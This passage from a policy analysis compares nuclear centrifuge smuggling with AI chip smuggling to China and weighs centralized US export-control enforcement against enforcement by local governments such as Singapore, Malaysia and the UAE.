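Whether a control has failed depends partly on how the buyer benefits from the goods. A *threshold good* is of little use until the buyer has enough of it to achieve something important. With a *quantity good*, each additional unit is about as useful as the one before. Centrifuges for a weapons programme are closer to threshold goods, and AI accelerators are closer to quantity goods.

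Libya's planned 10,000 centrifuges could have made material for about ten bombs a year. If output is proportional to the number of machines, a control that stopped nine-tenths of the order could still have left Libya with 1,000 centrifuges, enough to make material for one bomb a year. Pakistan did get a working enrichment plant, and after that, stricter controls elsewhere could slow its programme but not reverse it.

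By contrast, a control that stopped 90 percent of chip smuggling would achieve most of its purpose. Epoch AI's median estimate would fall from 660,000 to 66,000, and the smuggled share of computing power inside China would fall from about a third to about 5 percent. Even stopping half would be worthwhile. If China's computing power doubled every year, removing the smuggled third would set the country back by about seven months.

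The smuggled share also depends on whether the total includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI's figure of a third appears to leave out. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, more than twice its estimate of smuggled chips. With rented chips included, smuggling accounts for about 16 percent of its total of 2.8 million. These rentals were mostly legal before November, so preventing all smuggling would not have affected this larger source of computing power.

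### Parts without a plant

Libya's order also shows why a successful shipment of centrifuge parts may achieve nothing. A centrifuge needs all of its components, so the scarcest one limits the number of working machines. Libya received casings for its main plant, but they could not enrich uranium without rotors.

A threshold therefore helps the authorities as well as the smuggler. Because the network needed a complete supply chain, governments needed to block only one essential component. But the parts last for years. Libya could have stored its casings until someone found a way to make rotors, and a control that had worked until then would have failed all at once.

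AI servers are useful as soon as they arrive, so governments don't get this second chance. A server with eight H100s can run a model on its own. Large clusters do need more equipment, including fast network switches. C4ADS found that a medical centre at Peking University had bought Nvidia network equipment covered by US controls.

Smuggled chips may also be harder to keep running. Nvidia says it services and supports only authorised products, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. But Nvidia has an interest in making smuggled chips seem like a bad purchase, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers could repair them. Buyers paid high prices anyway, so they presumably expected most of the chips to work.

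### When a few thousand chips are enough

A small share of China's total can still be enough for a particular project. If the 917 Singapore servers held 7,336 H100s, those chips would make up only 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of that total. Connected in one data centre, they could in about 16 days do as much computing as it took to train DeepSeek's V3, a model that attracted worldwide attention.

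Military users may need even fewer chips. A laboratory that wants to analyse satellite images or adapt an existing model may manage with a few servers, and further shipments would add little to that project. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found that the armed forces kept acquiring restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began, although the controls caused shortages and other difficulties.

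The same chip can therefore be a threshold good for one user and a quantity good for another. The controls have already failed if they are meant to keep every useful AI chip away from the Chinese military. If they are meant to limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, smuggling has only weakened them. American officials have given military reasons for the policy, but the controls are much better suited to limiting China's total supply of AI chips.

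The AI threshold also rises over time, because the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown quickly, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same. The 7,336 chips in the Singapore example could match the training compute of a notable model from late 2024 in 16 days, but they would be a small cluster for a company competing with the best models of 2026. Smugglers therefore have to keep delivering newer chips in larger numbers, which gives the authorities more chances to catch them, but only if enforcement continues.

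## National or centralized enforcement: the arguments tested

The disagreement is about which government should lead export control enforcement and what the drawbacks are, since hardly anyone wants one government to enforce every control or each to work entirely alone. For weapons-related goods, Arnold and Salisbury (2019) found in *Going it Alone* that American enforcement abroad can disrupt networks hiding in other countries, but also gives those countries less reason to carry out their own duties under Resolution 1540. If both findings are right, the United States could win its cases but leave its partners weaker at enforcement.

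### The case for centralized US enforcement

When every state enforces for itself, smugglers can choose the one with the weakest enforcement. According to one argument, the United States can avoid this problem for AI chips because its rules apply to a chip wherever it goes, the companies and countries that need chips will obey, and US officials will notice if they don't.

#### 1. Shared enforcement is as weak as its weakest state

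In its study of the Mayrow network, the Institute for Science and International Security blamed the UAE, Malaysia and other governments for failing to enforce tough laws against companies on their territory. Smugglers had many other countries to choose from. *The Long Arm*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center on American enforcement abroad, cites UN figures from around 2018. Of 193 member states, 137 had laws on nuclear exports, but only 84 had legal powers over transshipment and 60 had a catch-all control.

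Salisbury found, however, that smuggling networks also look for developed economies and personal connections, so most of the 109 countries without transshipment powers would be of little use to them. Khan's network could ship easily through Dubai but still hadn't delivered rotors for Libya's main plant. Chip smugglers need only an airport, a freight forwarder and somewhere to store the servers for a few weeks. The premise therefore holds better for moving goods than for making them, and better for chips than for centrifuges.

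Centralized enforcement can also fail. The institute's study concluded that even the strict American system could be exploited through transshipment, since Mayrow was buying American goods. And if the United States is the only enforcer, a lapse in American enforcement affects every hub at once, as it did during the 18 months when BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced.

#### 2. US rules can follow the chip

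No government had this kind of hold over Khan's suppliers, who could buy aluminium and lathes from competing firms in several countries. Computer-controlled machine tools are a closer comparison. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* cites estimates that Japan's Fanuc makes the controllers for 50 to 60 percent of these machines worldwide and Germany's Siemens makes them for another 20 to 25 percent. But Japanese and EU export controls generally cover only the first export. If a Chinese toolmaker builds a Siemens controller into a lathe and sells the lathe to Iran, German officials usually have no rule that covers the second sale, whereas American officials would have one if the product were a chip.

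However, a rule can apply to a chip wherever it goes without anyone knowing where the chip is, and such rules cause resentment. According to the same CSIS report, the EU and other allies have argued for decades that American controls of this kind are inconsistent with international law.

Without the American rules, though, there would often be no rule on the resale. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from CSIS, found that allies often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List, although they can generally control advanced chips that the multilateral regimes don't cover. The American rules also let prosecutors bring charges when a suspect is within reach, as in the Super Micro case. The premise is sound as a claim about legal authority.

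#### 3. Firms and states that need the chips will comply

*Allies As Collateral*, a 2026 law review article, attributes allied states' broad acceptance of American rules about their own economic choices to their dependence on the dollar, payment networks and American cloud services. Its finding that allies mostly go along with this arrangement is more persuasive because the article is critical of it.

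The day after Washington announced the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He was partly restating existing practice, since BIS had already inspected Megaspeed there in 2025.

Smugglers depend on the supply of chips as much as anyone, but a front company set up for one purchase has no future orders to lose. Governments that depend on the United States can also ignore its rules. CSIS writes that Emirati authorities respect UN sanctions but typically don't enforce sanctions imposed only by the United States or the EU. A study of thirty countries by Stinnett and colleagues, summarised in the Belfer Center report, found no link between a strategic partnership with the United States and more aggressive efforts against proliferation.

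A defender of the premise could answer that depending on a product few other companies can make is different from being an ally. Malaysia can't quickly replace Nvidia, while the UAE earned money from trade with Iran that Washington never offered to replace. That is fair, but it limits the premise to companies and governments with a lot to lose, such as cloud operators that plan to expand. Dependence has produced quick public promises, but nobody has published figures showing whether it also produces routine inspections.

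#### 4. Washington will notice when someone breaks the rules

This premise has the least support. Replica servers allegedly stood in for the real ones when Super Micro's own auditors visited, and BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, and it put BIS's enforcement budget at $55 million. That profit also exceeds the $122 million budget that Kessler later gave for 2026. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that BIS has lost many long-serving experts and sharply cut its staff's contact with foreign governments.

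Still, the US government could learn about chip diversion from insiders without watching every warehouse. American and British intelligence followed the *BBC China*'s cargo because they had sources inside the network. A large chip scheme also involves many people, including those who obtained, labeled and shipped the thousands of replicas that prosecutors describe. CNAS wants Congress to reward people who report chip smuggling, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already rewards whistleblowers. SEC whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of a penalty, and CNAS estimates from these rewards that their information has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. CNAS also suggests letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

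Rewards for informants would cost little and could expose schemes that inspectors miss. But an agency still has to act on what they report, and Congress is now asking whether BIS did so in the case of Megaspeed.

### The case for distributed enforcement

The case for national enforcement is that Malaysian officers can enter a Malaysian warehouse where servers are stored, know the local companies, and will enforce a rule more willingly if their own government agreed to it. This case also depends on the officers acting when the trade makes their country money.

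#### 1. Only the local state can search and arrest

The cases support this. Malaysian customs seized the servers at the airport, and Singapore's police kept Alice Huang's passport.

*Solving the jurisdictional conundrum* (Arnold, 2018) describes how the United States can act without local help. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property instead of the person. Dollar payments between two foreign companies often pass through an American bank, so a US court may be able to take the money without anyone being arrested. American agencies have used this method against Iranian and North Korean networks. The Belfer Center report also describes undercover stings and operations that lure suspects abroad.

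These methods reach money and people who travel, but they don't recover the goods. The report's main example is Karl Lee, a businessman in China whom US prosecutors accuse of supplying Iran's missile programme since the early 2000s. In 2014 he seemed to be expanding from graphite into gyroscopes for missile guidance. Similarly, seizing a chip smuggler's profits might deter the next shipment, but the servers would keep working for whoever has them.

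#### 2. States work harder at rules they helped to make

Arnold and Salisbury's finding about Resolution 1540 and the UAE's different treatment of UN and American sanctions both support this premise. American chip controls cost some allied economies more than others. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) makes the related argument that the United States must acknowledge and offset those costs if it wants allies to keep enforcing the controls.

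The Khan case is a problem for this view. Germany and Switzerland had helped negotiate the nuclear suppliers' rules, but the network still bought from companies in both countries. Malaysia wrote its own export control law and led the drafting seminars, with EU support, but the new system was slow to develop, according to NTI, a Washington nonproliferation group.

Research on Resolution 1540 and earlier export controls points to money and staff as well. Stinnett and colleagues found significant evidence that limited capacity explains why states fall short. Cupitt and colleagues found that scarce resources and the political burden of running a control system explained much of the variation between countries, and more of it than how threatened governments felt. Fuhrmann found that compliance depended on both willingness and capacity.

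Governments' willingness to enforce controls may matter more for chips than these studies suggest, because the studies covered controls whose purpose most governments accept. Few governments openly defend nuclear smuggling, but many see nothing wrong with a Chinese company owning an H100. Giving governments a say in the rules would therefore probably help more with chip controls, though they would still need money for customs officers.

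#### 3. Local authorities see trade that Washington cannot

An official in Washington would have had no reason to open the crates at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were marked as electric components. The police in Singapore can question a company's directors and demand its bank records.

But much of the trade, including most of the chips billed to Singapore, never passes through local customs. A distant observer can sometimes see more by comparing countries' records. C4ADS, which is based in Washington, found its 50 shipments in trade and corporate data. CSIS noticed that Iran reports importing far more machine tools and controllers from Turkey than Turkey reports sending, a gap that a customs officer with only the Turkish records would not see. Such gaps can come from ordinary errors, but they can also reveal Turkish companies arranging sales of goods that ship from elsewhere.

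Local authorities are better placed to check a particular crate or company, but outsiders can be better at tracing a route that crosses several countries. Dubai's authorities, for example, could not see the Khan network's direct flights from Pakistan.

#### 4. States that gain from the trade will still act

The UAE is the hardest case for this premise. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* lists economic incentives and a lack of enforcement capacity among the country's reasons for not tightening its controls further. It also suggests that Emirati leaders may have seen a strategic disadvantage in doing what Washington wanted. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* describes how the country passed its 2007 law and other reforms while efforts to expand its free zones created new openings for smugglers. According to CSIS, 95 percent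 of the UAE's direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were re-exports. Most of that trade may have been legal under Emirati law, but the country had a lot of business to lose from tighter controls.

Stinnett and colleagues found no support for the idea that economies heavily dependent on exports do less to implement Resolution 1540. This is mildly encouraging, but a country can pass a law to comply with the resolution and rarely enforce it. Overall dependence on exports is also a poor measure of how much a country earns from re-exports.

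Wong's comments on the November rule suggest that a state's willingness to enforce depends partly on how it gains from the trade. He said Singapore could manage a fall in transshipment and was more concerned about chips that companies use locally. If so, Singapore gives up little by stopping diverters and protects the local supply it values more. Malaysia has a harder choice, because some of its data-centre boom depends on Chinese customers. In the UAE, Iranian attacks led to a suspension of trade that years of diplomacy had not achieved. States that gain from the trade do act against it, but usually after someone else has made inaction worse for them, and for chips that has mostly been Washington.

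### Does pressure only move the route?

Many people expect smugglers to leave a hub as soon as operating there becomes difficult. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) thinks chip networks will probably move to new jurisdictions and ship components instead of finished machines. If they can do this easily, putting pressure on any one country achieves little.

Companies are easy to replace. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* describes an Iranian supply network that relied on Hong Kong company secretaries, firms that handle official paperwork for other companies. When one of them, Vfon, went dormant in 2023, its Chinese owner replaced it with another of his secretarial firms and gave that firm Vfon's email address. A year later, the replacement served as secretary to a new company set up to support the network's supplies.

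Moving to another country is harder, and the evidence from Dubai is mixed. Some of Mayrow's orders moved to Malaysia, but the move began before the UAE closed the company. Individual buyers moved when the United States named them, but the 2007 law does not appear to have driven the wider trade away, since CSIS reports that the UAE has been Iran's top source of imports in recent years.

A much larger shift may have begun in 2026. Iran launched more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE between February and May, and by 25 April Pakistan had reportedly authorised re-exports to Iran through its ports and territory. Before the UAE suspended trade with Iran, CSIS expected new routes through Pakistan and across the Caspian Sea. Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan have little capacity to check the goods' end users, and the United States and its allies would find it harder to intercept ships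 on the Caspian than in the Gulf. This is a forecast, but it suggests that most trade stays in a hub until the hub is nearly unusable, and that the replacement may be harder to police.

The chip routes are harder to interpret. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, says related trade through Singapore and Malaysia surged after the United States restricted sales to China in 2022. Some of that was probably diversion, but both countries also have data centres that needed chips. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and the Florida indictment describes exports through both Thailand and Malaysia. Because these routes overlapped, they show that smugglers already had alternatives when Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, but not that smugglers left Malaysia for somewhere else.

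Vietnam's case suggests that a licence requirement may not close a route, because BIS began requiring licences for exports there in late 2023, early in the period that C4ADS studied. India is a better test of future displacement because it is not among the five countries in the November rule. CSIS suggests that officials watch for rising exports to countries with no obvious demand for the goods. That method works better for gas turbines sent to a small Caspian state than for AI servers sent to India, where many legitimate companies want them.

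Salisbury's research on hubs also gives reason to doubt that smugglers can relocate anywhere. They need people they trust and a country where their orders look normal. Each move takes time and forces them to deal with strangers, any of whom might be an informant. Displacement therefore makes pressure on a single hub less effective, but not useless.

The evidence favours whoever can act against several hubs quickly. The EU created a tool in June 2023 to restrict sales to countries that pass goods on to Russia, but did not use it until April 2026, when it banned the sale of certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The United States imposed its November licence requirement on five countries at once. This speed is an advantage, although BIS took three years to extend its licence requirement from countries such as Vietnam to Malaysia.

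### Does the leverage wear out?

American pressure depends on buyers having no good alternative, and each use of it gives them a reason to find one. CSIS warns that such controls can push foreign companies to design American content out of their products. Buyers can also switch suppliers, as Iran did when it largely replaced imported German machine tools with Chinese ones, which are adequate for most of its needs.

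Chips have been harder to replace. In early 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and unable to fill the gap in the short term. Many Chinese buyers evidently still prefer Nvidia chips, since they keep paying smugglers for them. The leverage is real for now, but nobody knows how long it will last. That is a reason to use it for agreements that would still be useful to both sides after it is gone.

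### Proposals that combine the two

A *shared importer registry* would record each AI server's serial numbers, the company that imported it, and any later sale. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of importers and wants to keep its own records, and CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS of every re-export and change of owner. If Malaysia's records matched those at BIS, a customs officer in Kuala Lumpur could check a crate against them, and BIS could see which servers had disappeared. This would strengthen two premises, that Washington will notice a breach and that local officials can see the trade. The registry would not address rented computing power unless it also covered data centres' large customers. Each government would have to trust the other not to leak the list.

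*Joint investigations* would combine evidence from one country with the power to search in another. Singapore and the United States have agreed to keep open lines of communication on the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). This is a modest promise, and Singapore might want more because it has complained about missing information.

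The Belfer Center report counted about 50 American agreements on legal assistance in criminal cases and about 80 on customs cooperation, so a shortage of agreements is not the main problem. The customs agreements don't guarantee access to people, ports or facilities. American investigators have also been reluctant to use channels for sharing financial information in unfriendly countries because they fear tipping off the suspect. The report recommends updating the legal assistance treaties so that both sides define export offences in compatible ways. That would help most when a suspect has broken an American rule without making a false statement that is a crime under local law.

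*More American officers abroad* would also help Washington notice breaches. In 2015, American officials carried out more than 1,000 end-use checks in 55 countries, covering all kinds of goods. Wong's offer to facilitate checks would be most useful if officers could arrive at short notice and switch on the servers. The officers would still need Singapore's police to seize anything. C4ADS recommends sustained cooperation with regional governments and continued checks on buyers after a sale. This would require the officers and local consent.

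A *plurilateral chip regime*, an agreement among a limited group of countries, would give more states a part in making the rules. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, argue that the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave a core group of allies the opportunity to create one. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls for a "nimble and sectoral-focused" regime alongside Wassenaar. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* says that several chip firms also want better coordination so they can plan their investments.

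The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also called for plurilateral controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025). But it wanted them to include all existing and future American controls, so allies that joined would have no meaningful part in writing the rules. A regime limited to close allies would also leave out most of the hubs, the same mistake the nuclear suppliers made before 2003. To be worthwhile, a chip regime would need to include Singapore and Malaysia from the start and give them a real say over what it controls.

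The most promising offer to the hubs is access to chips in return for verified controls. A country would register its servers and accept surprise inspections, and its approved data centres could then buy chips without a licence for each order. Tham reports that Singapore and the United States agreed on 17 November to follow up on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. Earlier in the year, BIS had considered basing licensing on how much computing power a company wanted, but it withdrew the draft, according to a Fudan University analysis. The volume a company buys is easier to measure than its honesty, but a limit on volume doesn't reward companies for being careful.

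Such an exchange would give states that profit from the chip trade a reason to police it, and would reward companies for complying before anyone threatens them. It could also meet part of Park's concern about costs. It works only if the conditions are public and the same for everyone. The UAE's upgrade has given other governments reason to doubt that inspections determine who gets upgraded.

Washington would also have to keep its side of the agreement. If Malaysia had its own copy of the registry and a permit law independent of American rules, its customs officers could keep checking crates even if BIS lost interest again.
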